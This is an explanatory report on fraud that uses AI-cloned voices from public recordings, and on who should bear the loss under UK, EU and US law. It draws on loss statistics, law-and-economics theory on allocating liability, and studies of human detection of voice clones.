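# Who bears the burden of defence against AI impersonation built on public personal data

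## How does public personal data become an impersonation, and who could stop it?

Impersonation fraud, the crime of pretending to be someone else to get money, is far older than computing. For most of its history, impostors used forged letters, uniforms or bad telephone lines, because copying a particular private person's voice or face took rare talent or a lot of recorded material. Generative AI (software that learns from large collections of examples to produce new text, sound, images or video) has removed most of that obstacle. People publish recordings of their voices and details of their lives every day for ordinary reasons. A few seconds of speech can be enough to copy a voice, and a public profile supplies the names and circumstances that make a story believable.

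When such a deception works, the victim sends money and often does not get it back. The law can leave the loss with the victim or shift it to a company that was involved, such as a bank, an online platform, a phone network or the maker of the AI tool. The UK, the EU and the US have chosen differently. People who argue over these choices keep returning to the factual question of who could have noticed the fraud and what they could have seen.

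### Following one call

A young woman posts a public video in which she talks to the camera for half a minute. Her profile names her home town and her mother. A criminal uses the audio to clone her voice and phones her mother. Posing as the daughter, the criminal says there has been an accident, asks for £6,000 within the hour and reads out the details of the account it has to go to. The mother opens her banking app, passes its security checks and sends the money. The receiving account belongs to a stranger, and it is empty by evening.

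The sum is realistic. Figures in the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade association of British banks and payment companies, work out at about £9,200 per case in 2025 when the criminal posed as the police or a bank, and about £2,000 when the criminal posed as another organisation. In the EU and US versions of the example, the mother sends the local equivalent.

An impersonation starts with material that is lawfully public. The platform that hosts the video may know which accounts watched it, but a criminal looks like any other viewer. Data brokers, companies that compile and sell records about people, can add addresses, phone numbers and the names of relatives. A broker knows who bought a record but much less often knows why. UK Finance describes criminals researching their targets in this way before an impersonation, using information from social media, data breaches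 and earlier scams. The daughter has no part in what follows, and may learn that someone has copied her voice only when her mother rings to ask whether she is all right.

The criminal then uses a tool to clone the voice. The developer is the company that builds an AI model or tool, and the deployer is the company that offers it to users. One company may be both. A deployer that sells cloning as an online service receives the recording and the words the voice is to speak, and often has an account name and payment details too. Unless it checks, it does not know whose voice it has received or whether that person agreed. But the criminal may not need a service. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) points to open-source cloning software that people run on their own computers. When a criminal uses such software, the developer has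 already released it and sees nothing of the crime, and the criminal is the only deployer.

Investigators may never find out which tool made the voice. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, went through 962 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports about harm involving AI. The cases with no known developer or deployer mostly involved deepfakes, synthetic imitations of real people. (The collection depends on what journalists cover and what contributors submit, so its proportions say little about AI harm in general.)

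The cloned voice reaches the mother through a phone network. The operator knows which number placed the call, how the call entered its system and how long it lasted, and it can sometimes tell that the number on the mother's screen is false, but it does not listen to the call. If the criminal had used a message or an advertisement instead, an online platform would have carried it and known more, because a platform usually stores the content and keeps a record of the account that posted it.

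According to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), 58% of British scams in which the victim made the payment in the first half of 2026 started on online platforms and 16% on telecoms networks, but each channel accounted for a third of the money lost. Phone scams therefore tend to take more from each victim. These shares come from UK Finance, which campaigns for platforms and phone companies to carry more of the cost, and they are based on what victims tell their banks. UK Finance warns that victims do not always know where a scam began, and the share of losses whose origin banks could not establish rose from 4% in 2022 to 24% in 2025.

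The mother is the only party who hears the voice. She also knows things about her daughter that no bank or network knows, and she could hang up and ring her daughter's own number. But the story is frightening, she has been given a deadline, and listeners struggle to tell this kind of imitation from a real voice.

Her bank is the sending payment firm (a payment firm sends or receives payments for customers). It recognises her, she is using her usual phone, and she passes the usual checks. It can also see that she has never paid this account before and that £6,000 is an unusually large payment for her. Some banks also analyse how a customer types and moves through the app for signs that someone is coaching her. British banks also run confirmation of payee, which compares the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account. UK Finance thinks such checks and warnings can help when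 a criminal diverts money from the person the customer meant to pay. They help less if the caller has told the mother the account holder's real name and explained why the account is in that name.

The receiving payment firm holds the mule account, which criminals use to receive and pass on stolen money. The firm doesn't know about the call, but it can see how old the account is, whether £6,000 fits the account's history, and how quickly the money leaves.

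That view can prevent large losses, as a case in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) shows. (IC3 is the Internet Crime Complaint Center, where the American public reports online crime.) In March 2025 an elderly house buyer in Missouri received an email, supposedly from the company handling the sale, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million to an account criminals were using. FBI staff got the account frozen and learned that other victims had paid into it too. The account's owner was the victim of a separate scam and was acting on instructions to forward $1 million to Hong Kong. A month later a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the freeze, the receiving bank queried the transfer with the sending bank, which recalled it.

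The outcome of most such cases depends on speed. In 2025 the FBI team that handles these requests intervened in 3,900 incidents and froze $679 million, 58% of the money at stake. That rate covers only the cases that reached the team, and the amount frozen is small compared with the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to all internet crime that year.

No party in the chain sees the whole fraud. A cloning service could know that the voice is synthetic without knowing that a payment will follow, while the two banks see the payment but don't hear the call. Some of the more promising defences try to combine what different parties know. A British scheme called Scams Signal, for instance, passes real-time signals from mobile networks to banks.

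### Whose payment, and whose voice

The law in all three places depends on whether the account holder authorised the payment. An unauthorised payment is one that the account holder did not make or approve, such as a transfer by a thief with stolen login details. In an authorised payment scam, the account holder makes the payment because a criminal has deceived them. British sources call this authorised push payment (APP) fraud, "push" because the payer sends the money out instead of letting a shop pull it in. The UK Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) describes a fraudster who poses as a genuine payee. UK Finance uses a wider definition, which covers any payment that goes to someone the customer did not intend to pay or whose purpose is fraudulent. The mother's £6,000 payment fits both definitions.

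A payment is unauthorised if the customer did not make it, even if a criminal deceived her into helping. For example, the caller might use the same cloned voice to persuade the mother to read out a security code, then make the transfer himself. Or he might clone the mother's own voice and use it to get through her bank's telephone security, deceiving the bank instead of her. There is little sign that this second method is widespread in Britain, where losses through telephone banking fell by 53% in 2025 to £7.9 million, the lowest on record. UK Finance attributes the fall partly to voice recognition software and partly to fewer people banking by phone.

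The scam wronged two people: the daughter, who was impersonated, and the mother, who was deceived. The daughter lost no money. Her complaint is that someone took her voice and used it without permission, and any claim she has will rest on privacy, data protection or rights in her own likeness. The mother's complaint is about the £6,000 she lost, since her own voice and image were not used. A law that gives the daughter a strong claim may not help the mother, and the criminal will still have the voice clone even if the mother gets a refund.

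Some impersonations cause harm without any payment, so rules about refunds do not cover them. Sharma and colleagues cite a school athletic director who used a cloned voice to attribute racist remarks to the school's principal. They also list sexual material that uses a person's voice without consent, including material depicting children. They argue that a film star can call on lawyers and get a platform's attention, whereas voice actors, minor internet personalities and ordinary people mostly cannot, which makes them more attractive targets.

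The law can move a loss from one party to another through fault-based liability, strict liability or a regulatory duty. Under fault-based liability, a party pays only if its conduct fell below some standard, usually reasonable care, and that failure caused the loss. The mother might have to show that her bank ignored a warning sign that a careful bank would have acted on. Under strict liability, she has to prove only the harm and the defendant's connection to it, and the defendant pays however careful it was. A regulatory duty is a requirement that a legislature or regulator sets in advance for a class of firms, and a public authority enforces it, typically with orders or fines. A breach does not automatically entitle the victim to anything. However, a regulator with the power to do so can require firms to repay victims, and if firms must repay even when they were careful, the duty works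 much like strict liability.

### What AI has changed

Sharma and colleagues trace how voice cloning became easy in stages. Early speech research relied on small sets of studio recordings. Researchers later collected speech in bulk (one collection holds more than a million clips of celebrities from YouTube) and trained models on many speakers at once. Such a model learns how voices differ in general, so it needs only enough audio of a new speaker to work out what is distinctive about that voice. It can then read any text aloud in that voice without further training. A great many people now have enough speech online for this, and the software is often free.

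Text generators have similarly made it easier to write the story that goes with the voice. PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025* relays the FBI's description of how criminals generate emails in the style of a company's chief executive and back them up with a cloned phone call, or script the conversations of an invented romantic partner. The running example is what the FBI calls a distress scam or grandparent scam, in which the criminal uses the cloned voice of a relative in an emergency. Tailoring a scam like this used to take a criminal hours per target, so most mass fraud was crude.

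It is harder to say how much the scale has grown. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, says in its foreword to UK Finance's report that scam attempts rose 62% in 2025 across more than a hundred million accounts at nine British institutions. It attributes the rise to more manipulation of customers and says that criminals use AI to refine and automate their attacks, but it does not separate the attempts that used AI from those that did not.

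The incident collections show how varied the risks are, but they are poor evidence of how often each occurs. Sharma and colleagues sorted 569 documented incidents, 1,067 reports from people in the US and 2,221 Reddit discussions into 82 kinds of risk, some of which people had experienced and some of which they only feared. These data also can't show how much more often a cloned voice succeeds than a stranger's voice with the same story. Measuring that would take an experiment in which researchers try matched approaches, with and without AI, on consenting participants. There is a strong case that AI has made impersonation cheaper and more personal, but the size of its effect on victims' losses is still a guess.

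### What the official totals count

| Place and period | Reported loss | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2025 | £1,279.8m, of which £576.4m in authorised payment scams | Confirmed cases from UK Finance's members |
| UK, January to June 2026 | £659.5m, of which £316m in authorised payment scams | The same |
| Ireland, 2025 | €180m | Fraud losses in the Central Bank of Ireland's figures |
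| US, 2025 | $20.9bn | Complaints to the FBI, including crimes such as ransomware |

Losses to authorised payment scams in the UK rose by 19% in 2025, and losses in the first half of 2026 were 22% higher than a year earlier. The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026) puts the Irish increase at more than a quarter. Ireland is a small EU member state, so its figure may indicate the direction of losses across the EU but not their total. In the US, AARP, an organisation for older Americans, puts the rise at 26%, with people aged 60 and over reporting losses of $7.7 billion.

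These numbers cannot be compared fairly between countries. The British data come from banks and include money that a bank later recovered. The American data come from voluntary complaints, almost $1.6 billion of the total comes from complainants abroad, and the FBI's crime categories do not separate authorised payments from unauthorised ones.

Few official figures isolate AI, mainly because of how fraud is recorded. A bank can record a payment and the kind of story that persuaded the customer to make it, but the payment carries no trace of the software behind the voice. UK Finance sorts authorised scams into eight types by story, and none is specific to AI or to a relative's cloned voice. The nearest is "Impersonation: Other", whose description refers to criminals posing as a utility company, a communications provider or a government department.

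The FBI has gone further. In 2025, as Techlicious reports, it began to tag complaints that involve AI, and it logged more than 22,000 of them, with losses of $893 million. That is about 4% of all reported losses. The bureau says the true number could be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and it very probably is, because a complaint tends to mention AI only if the victim suspected it. A mother who thinks a gifted mimic rang her will not mention it. (Errors can run the other way as well: some victims will blame AI for a call that a human made.)

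Investment scams account for $632 million of the $893 million. Distress scams, the category that matches the mother's case, account for just over $5 million. Even if the real figure for distress scams were twenty times as large, it would be around $100 million, compared with $8.6 billion for investment scams of every kind.

British figures support the same conclusion. Losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff fell from £137.3 million in 2021 to £55.5 million in 2025, while cloning tools were spreading. UK Finance thinks public campaigns and payment warnings probably caused the fall. Losses to purchase, investment, romance and advance fee scams grew to record levels. The fall in classic impersonation makes it unlikely that the British totals include a large wave of cloned bank officials and police officers. It does not prove that AI matters little, because AI can also write the messages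 and supply the faces for the scams that grew. The totals cannot be used to judge how often criminals clone relatives, such as a victim's daughter.

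## By what tests should the burden be placed?

Once the mother's £6,000 has gone, a legal rule can only decide who bears that loss. But the rule also influences who tries to prevent the next fraud, because banks, platforms and customers know it in advance. Most of the theory about allocating losses was developed for accidents, such as cars hitting pedestrians, and it fits fraud awkwardly because a fraud has a culprit. The criminal should pay, but the police seldom find him in time, which leaves a choice among people and firms who did not commit the crime.

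### The cheapest precaution

The American law professor Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should keep down the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. The book's best-known idea is the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a given harm most cheaply. On this view, that party should sometimes pay for prevention (Federalist Society, *best cost avoider*).

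Under the least-cost avoider test, nobody in government has to know which precaution is best. A party that bears the whole loss has a reason to prevent it if prevention costs less, and otherwise to pay for the loss, which is then less wasteful. A legislature still has to pick the right party, and calling a party the least-cost avoider implies neither blame nor sympathy. Cirace (1992), in *A Theory of Negligence and Products Liability*, treats cases where the plaintiff is the least-cost avoider separately from cases where the defendant is. If one question about a childhood pet would have exposed the caller, the mother may have been the least-cost avoider.

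For testing a single precaution, American lawyers use a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Hand asked whether the burden of the precaution was smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the more useful version counts only the drop in probability:

B < (p₀ − p₁) × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, p₀ the probability of the harm without it, p₁ the probability with it, and L the loss if the harm happens. B has to include the nuisance to honest people, because a bank that holds suspicious payments for questioning will also delay some genuine house deposits.

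### A worked example

Suppose criminals attempt cloned-voice fraud 1,000 times. Twenty attempts succeed, with a loss of £5,000 each, for a total of £100,000. The table lists four possible precautions, with invented figures. Each percentage applies to the loss remaining after the other precautions.

| Precaution | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Saving if nobody else acts | Net gain if nobody else acts |
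|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance by all 1,000 targets | £50,000 | 30% | £30,000 | −£20,000 |
| Screening by banks | £20,000 | 50% | £50,000 | £30,000 |
| Checks by platforms | £15,000 | 40% | £40,000 | £25,000 |
| Developer's check that the speaker consented | £5,000 | 10% | £10,000 | £5,000 |

Bank screening costs £20 per attempt and lowers an attempt's chance of success from 2% to 1%. With £5,000 at stake, that reduces the expected loss by £50, so screening is worth having under the formula.

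If the bank alone acts, it spends £20,000 and £50,000 of fraud remains, for a total cost of £70,000. Adding the platform's checks costs another £15,000 and prevents 40% of the remaining fraud, or £20,000. The total falls to £65,000, the lowest for any combination of the four. A legislature that looked for a single least-cost avoider would choose only the bank and waste £5,000.

The developer's consent check saves more than it costs when nobody else does anything. When the bank and platform both act, only £30,000 of fraud is left, and the check costs £5,000 to prevent a tenth of that, or £3,000. It prevents so little because criminals who meet it switch tools. It would be worth having if switching were hard enough that it stopped more than a sixth of the remaining fraud. The economic case for a duty on developers therefore depends heavily on whether criminals can switch, and the free cloning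 software that already runs on home computers makes that case weaker. The case is stronger in a country whose banks and platforms do little.

At £50 per target, vigilance would cost more than it saves. With the bank and platform measures in place, it would save £9,000, so it would be justified only if it cost less than £9 per target. Constant suspicion of phone calls costs more than that, but a habit of ringing relatives back before sending them money might not.

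### Why splitting the loss can fail

If the bank and the platform split the remaining fraud losses, the platform may not run checks that would save more than they cost. Suppose the bank already screens, £50,000 of losses remain, and each firm pays half. The platform's checks would cost £15,000 and prevent £20,000 of fraud, but the platform would save only £10,000, so it doesn't run them.

An equal split can also lead each party to wait for the other to act first. If the platform had acted first, the bank too would have lost money by acting, because screening would have cost it £20,000 and saved it £15,000. Changing the percentages doesn't solve the problem. The platform must bear at least three-quarters of the loss for its checks to save it as much as they cost, and once those checks are in place, the bank must bear at least two-thirds for the same to be true of screening. Those shares add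 up to more than the whole loss.

A rule that depends on what the platform did works better. Suppose the platform owes the whole £50,000 if it omits the checks and nothing if it carries them out. It will then spend the £15,000 on the checks. The bank bears the remaining £30,000 and still has a reason to screen, because it would bear £60,000 if it didn't. Both firms act, and the total cost is £65,000, the lowest available.

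This solution requires more of the authorities than Calabresi's principle does, because they have to specify the checks. It also makes the platform liable for £50,000 if it fails to prevent £20,000 of fraud, so the platform would comply even with a useless requirement costing £45,000. Liability for only the £20,000 caused by skipping the checks would still be enough to make the platform carry them out, but a court would have to work out which frauds they would have stopped.

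### How much of a risky thing people do

The formula for care leaves out how often people do the risky thing in the first place. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, built this into a model of accidents between injurers and victims. In its simplest version, the benefit to society is

W = a(x, y) − y × l(x)

where x is how carefully the injurer acts, y is how much of the activity the injurer does, a is what the injurer gets out of it after the trouble of being careful, and l is the expected loss to victims for each unit of activity. A driver who is liable only for carelessness can drive with due care and then ignore the second half of the equation. He will go out on a whim, although every extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk. Under strict liability he pays for all the harm, so his own interest matches W, and he chooses both the right care and the right mileage.

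A cloning service is like a business in this model that harms strangers. If it owes nothing so long as it performs the required checks, its price won't include the cost of the frauds that get past them, and it will sell more cloning than it would if it paid for those frauds. Shavell makes the same point about taxis. If their operators must pay for harm to the pedestrians they hit, fares go up and people take fewer rides.

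But victims also choose how much to do. Pedestrians decide how far to walk, and bank customers decide how readily to send money in response to a phone call. Shavell proved that when both sides affect the risk, no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can lead both to choose the right levels of care and activity. Each side chooses the right amount of activity only if it bears all the losses. One way round this is to combine liability for carelessness with a tax on the injurer's activity, because the injurer pays the tax but the victim doesn't receive it. Victims don't receive a regulator's fine either, which is one reason to consider fining platforms or developers as well as making them compensate people.

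The model also bears on whether competition alone, without liability, would make banks take enough care. Shavell's example is food poisoning. If diners knew how clean each kitchen was, dirty restaurants would lose customers and liability would be unnecessary. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that spends money on hygiene can't charge more for it, so standards stay low without liability. If diners misjudge even the average, only strict liability, with a defence against careless customers, leads them to buy the right number of meals. Bank customers are surely more like the diners who don't know how clean each kitchen is. The mother could compare fees and apps before choosing a bank, but she had little way of knowing how well each bank's software detected payments made under deception.

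Shavell keeps the model tractable by leaving out people's dislike of risk, the cost of running the legal system and the fairness of the distribution, all of which matter in a fraud case.

### Spreading the loss, and what refunds do to care

A loss of £5,000 can mean missed rent for one household, while £30,000 shared among 100,000 bank customers comes to 30p each. Calabresi counted the hardship that follows a loss as a separate harm, which spreading the loss can reduce. This is an argument for placing the burden on large payment firms and platforms rather than victims, even if neither the firms nor the platforms could prevent any fraud. The mother could also spread the loss by buying insurance, but the people most exposed to scams may be the least likely to buy it.

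Spreading losses creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Suppose that in the worked example each target takes £1 worth of trouble to ring the relative back, and that this stops a tenth of the frauds that the bank and platform miss. Without the call, each target's expected loss is £30, so the call saves £3 on average and is worth making. With a guaranteed refund, it saves the target nothing. If all 1,000 targets stop calling, they avoid £1,000 of trouble but let through an expected £3,000 of fraud.

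Lawmakers can leave part of the loss with the customer, usually through an excess (a first slice that the firm does not refund) or by refusing refunds to people who were very careless. In the example, a small excess gives the target little reason to ring back. After the bank and platform have acted, the target has a 0.6% chance of losing money, and ringing back reduces that by 0.06 percentage points. The excess would have to be about £1,670, a third of the loss, for the call to be worth £1 to someone thinking only of money.

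People don't make these calculations, and the kind of scam matters. Moral hazard arises only when a customer suspects a risk and decides to take it. An investor who half doubts a website might well go ahead because the bank will refund him. A mother who believes her daughter is lying injured by a road is not thinking about refunds, and a refund won't make up for the fright. The theory therefore predicts that refunds will make people more careless about investments and purchases than about emergencies. It also predicts some false claims from people who were never deceived. Finding out whether customers in Britain became less careful after refunds became compulsory requires measurement.

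Firms have the same incentive problem. A platform that never pays for the scams it carries has little financial reason to look for them, just as a fully refunded customer has little financial reason to call back to verify the caller.

### Defendants who are poor or hidden

Liability affects behaviour only if the defendant expects to pay. Suppose the developer in the example has £20,000 in assets and is liable for all £100,000 of fraud, and nobody else takes precautions. The £5,000 consent check would cut its liability to £90,000, but either sum would bankrupt it, so it has no financial reason to install the check.

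A rich developer may escape liability because the tool used to clone a voice is hard to trace. If victims trace it in one case out of ten, the developer expects to pay £10,000 without the check and £9,000 with it. The £1,000 saving is again too small to justify spending £5,000 on the check. Courts could multiply damages by ten to compensate for the untraced cases, but few small companies could pay that much.

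In 1984 Shavell compared liability with safety regulation on these grounds. Regulation works better where those who cause harm could not pay for it or would probably avoid being sued, because an inspector can require precautions before harm occurs. Liability works better where firms know more than the regulator about their risks and the cost of reducing them. It can also be cheaper to run, since nobody has to go to court until harm occurs. Large banks know a great deal about payment fraud, have money and are easy to find, so liability suits them. Rules set in advance suit a small cloning company better. Neither method works against an anonymous programmer who has already put free software online.

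When a wrongdoer is out of reach, the law can instead place liability on a party whose services the wrongdoer needs. Reinier Kraakman, an American legal scholar, called such parties gatekeepers in a 1986 article and gave conditions for making them liable. Ordinary penalties must be failing to deter the wrongdoers, and the gatekeeper must have too little reason of its own to step in. The gatekeeper must also be able to stop the misconduct reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoers have, and at a reasonable cost. A bank does fairly well on reliability, because a criminal who wants a transfer needs an account somewhere, although he can look for a bank with lax checks. A cloning service does badly, for the same reason that the developer's check prevented so little fraud in the example.

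Doug Lichtman and Eric Posner, also American legal scholars, applied similar reasoning to internet service providers in 2006. They argued that providers should bear some liability for the viruses and worms that pass through their networks, because the law mostly cannot reach the people who write this malware and providers are well placed to detect it. Phone networks and platforms are in a comparable position with impersonation fraud.

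Gatekeeper liability can lead firms to refuse honest business. If a bank earns 60p on a £6,000 transfer and must refund the full amount when the transfer turns out to be a scam, refusing is more profitable whenever the chance of fraud is above one in 10,000. Angry customers will restrain the bank to some degree, but less so when they are people whom other banks don't want either, such as new migrants whose accounts have no history.

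### Fairness, and what AI experts think

Under these cost tests, it doesn't matter who created the danger. The mother did not build the cloning tool or make any money from it, and her daughter only posted a video. Many people would say that a company profiting from a risky product owes something to the strangers it puts at risk, even if someone else could have prevented the harm more cheaply. That view would put the burden on developers, and perhaps on platforms that earn money from fraudulent advertisements, whereas the worked example puts it first on the bank. The bank has a fair complaint if it did everything a careful bank would do, and so do its other customers, some of them poorer than the victim, if refunds raise their fees.

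A recourse claim can ease this conflict. The mother can easily find her bank, which refunds her and then recovers money from another party that contributed to the loss. She doesn't have to prove what happened inside three or four companies. For the reasons in the worked example, the claim will do more to prevent fraud if it depends on whether the other party took a specified precaution than if it splits every loss by a fixed percentage.

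*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how specialists would assign responsibility. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 kinds of AI risk, using the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, see what the others answered and why, and may then revise. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 93 claimed expertise in fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

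Experts rated vulnerability and responsibility on scales from 1 to 5. The median vulnerability rating for AI users and for "affected stakeholders", such as members of the public, was 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Affected stakeholders mostly received a median of 2 or 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose AI received 4 or 5 for responsibility across nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received the same across most of them. These are general patterns, not ratings for fraud alone. For fraud, Saeri and colleagues report that the experts judged finance and insurance highly vulnerable.

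The experts agree less in their written comments on fraud. One thought it a mistake to hold governments and regulators responsible for AI fraud, since their job is to make somebody else deal with it, and compared this to holding judges responsible for crimes. Another wrote that AI financial scams already cost over $20 billion a year, a rate that would reach the study's $100 billion threshold for financial catastrophe within five years. The comment gives no source, and the $893 million in losses that Americans linked to AI in their 2025 complaints to the FBI, though surely an undercount, is far below $20 billion. The best argument against putting responsibility on developers comes from a comment about discrimination, a different risk. This expert wrote that if knife-makers had to answer for stabbings, they would sell blunt knives and attackers would pick up clubs.

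The high rating for developers is weaker support for a duty to compensate than it looks. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a 5 could mean that developers ought to act, that they are able to, or that they helped to cause the harm. The researchers did not ask what any precaution would cost or how well it would work, so the ratings can't identify a least-cost avoider. The fraud category also combines impersonation for money with plagiarism and humiliating sexual images, and a developer might be much better placed to prevent one of these than another.

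The ratings of responsibility also had no separate category for banks, online platforms or phone networks, the parties at the centre of the mother's case. The experts rated seven types of actor, which the researchers adapted from American and Australian government standards. A bank might count as a deployer of AI, a user or an affected stakeholder, depending on the situation.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study, and two of the many co-authors work there. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's own summary, also lists people from financial services among the experts. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank reviewed the design but did not influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data, and nothing in the results suggests otherwise. Still, banks would benefit if lawmakers placed more of the cost of fraud on developers. The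 survey rated how vulnerable the finance sector is but did not rate banks' responsibility separately, so lawmakers cannot use it to compare the responsibility of banks and developers.

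## How far can individuals protect themselves?

Only the people involved can take some precautions. The daughter chose to post her video, and the mother could have hung up and called her daughter's own number, which would have taken a minute. People can also learn to resist a particular kind of scam, as the fall in British losses to scammers posing as police officers and bank staff may show. Guaranteed refunds also create moral hazard, which is one argument for the UK's standard of caution, the care customers must take to keep their right to a refund.

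The case for posting less is weaker than the case for calling back to check who phoned. When a scammer clones a daughter's voice to defraud her mother, the daughter controls the recordings but has little of her own money at stake. To be safe, she would also have to post almost nothing. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people from two short recordings of each. She would have to stay out of her friends' and employer's videos too, and most people would think that a lot to give up to avoid a crime that will probably never affect their family.

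### Can people hear the difference?

Barrington and colleagues tested the clones on 604 listeners in two experiments. In the first, 304 people heard two clips in a row and said whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some of the voices were artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they answered "same person" about 80% of the time. By comparison, the typical listener gave that answer for only 11% of pairs in which two real people had similar voices. In the second experiment, 300 people heard single clips and labelled each one real or AI-generated. They were right about 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would have given 50%.

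At that accuracy, a person on the phone who suspects a cloned voice would usually be wrong if clones are rare. Suppose 1,000 parents get an urgent request for money in their child's voice, and ten of the calls are clones (an invented rate). The parents would correctly suspect about six of the clones, but they would also suspect about 323 real children. A parent who thought the voice sounded artificial would be right less than 2% of the time, and would have good reason to ignore the suspicion.

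Voice clones seem to be harder to spot than other artificial voices. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, each with 50 British listeners. In the first, listeners labelled 81% of real voices as human but only 41% of generic AI voices, which imitate nobody in particular. In the second, they labelled 62% of real voices as human and 58% of clones made from about four minutes of speech. When the researchers mixed all three kinds together, listeners labelled 72% of real voices and 70% of clones as human. The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from every clip, so listeners had fewer clues than they might get on a phone call.

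Most of these experiments use neutral sentences, but *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the openings of scam calls about bank fraud, unpaid tax, a lottery and a prize. Its 22 participants judged 16 clips and got 37.5% right, worse than guessing. Most took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The sample was very small, the AI voices were generic, and the human speakers read out scripted "ums", which may have made them sound false.

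*I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026) reports an even lower number. It asked 47 Americans to mark the passages in each recording that sounded fake, and they marked only 8.3% of the speech in fully synthetic clips. That figure makes them look worse than they were, because their combined marks covered part of every one of those clips. People often noticed something wrong but underestimated how much of the recording it affected. They were also overconfident, with an average confidence of 71.5% when the group's verdict was right for 12 of the 20 clips (60%).

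Professional expertise doesn't solve the problem either. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the only three people in the Czech Republic who routinely compare voices for criminal cases. On average, they caught 94% of the fake English sentences and 84% of the fake Czech ones made with a 2022 open-source tool, but only 65% and 63% of those made with a 2024 commercial tool. The two examiners tended to make opposite mistakes. In the Czech test, one recognised all 16 genuine sentences but caught only four of 16 from full clones made with the newer tool. The other caught all 16 cloned sentences but wrongly called 11 of the genuine ones synthetic. A parent who listened like the second examiner might avoid fraud but would disbelieve most genuine calls from her own child.

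Estimates of how well people detect deepfakes vary widely. Malinka and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 56 studies, with more than 86,000 participants, in which non-experts averaged 55.5% accuracy. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 listening studies, many of which found accuracy between 60% and 80%, and reports that the choice of cloning system alone can change the result by up to 20 percentage points. Many of the higher figures come from older systems. Even the 2025 and 2026 papers mostly test clones made with tools from 2024 or earlier, so listeners facing today's tools probably do worse.

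Faces are no safer as a sign of identity. According to Barrington and colleagues, people do no better than chance at telling real portraits from AI-generated ones, and Lavan and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged artificial faces to be human more often than real ones. Accuracy on video ranges from slightly above chance to 80% or more, and the best scores come from political speeches, whose speakers most viewers already know well. Asking the caller to switch on a camera would make the criminal's job harder but would not settle who was calling.

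### Does a mother know her daughter's voice?

Nearly all these listeners heard strangers, whereas a mother has been listening to her daughter for decades. Lavan and colleagues caution that people may judge a voice differently when they know the speaker. The direct evidence is thin and contradictory. In *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues, 2025), 28 Spaniards tried to tell real clips of Spanish celebrities from cloned ones. They were right 76.7% of the time for voices they knew and 73.9% for the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. The paper also cites an earlier survey of 200 people in which accuracy rose from about 50% for unfamiliar voices to about 80% for familiar ones. But in a study that Gohsen and colleagues review, people who heard a clone of a professor they knew recognised it as a clone only 37% of the time.

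Tests with a celebrity's or professor's voice are weak evidence of whether parents could detect a clone of their daughter's voice. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* is more relevant because it used clones of people whose friends were among the listeners. The 47 participants who rated a friend's voice found the clone no more trustworthy, competent or attractive than the recording, and sometimes less so. People who didn't know the speaker tended to prefer the clone. Familiar listeners therefore seem to notice some difference, but the participants were asked only to rate the voices, not to detect an impostor.

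Fear might wipe out whatever advantage the mother has. Gohsen and colleagues tested mild distraction on 30 people, who had to judge real and cloned newsreaders' voices while doing a simple memory task. The task did not generally make them less accurate, and in a second experiment, watching related news footage while listening helped. These results are only slightly reassuring, because keeping track of a sequence of items is very different from being told that one's daughter has had an accident. The newsreaders' voices were also clear, whereas a phone line discards part of the sound and a caller can blame any remaining flaws on a bad connection.

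### Training and warnings

Evidence is mixed on whether training helps people recognise deepfake speech. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 30 Mandarin speakers judge whether 297 sentences were human or AI speech, listen for about 12 minutes to stories labelled "human" or "AI", and then judge another 297 sentences. The participants were poor at the task beforehand and hardly better afterwards. After training, though, their brain responses to human and AI speech began to differ within a tenth of a second, and longer training might teach people to use that difference. Gohsen and colleagues mention an experiment in which training sessions helped, while Malinka and colleagues cite controlled experiments with no reliable improvement. Any skill people acquired would also go out of date as the tools changed.

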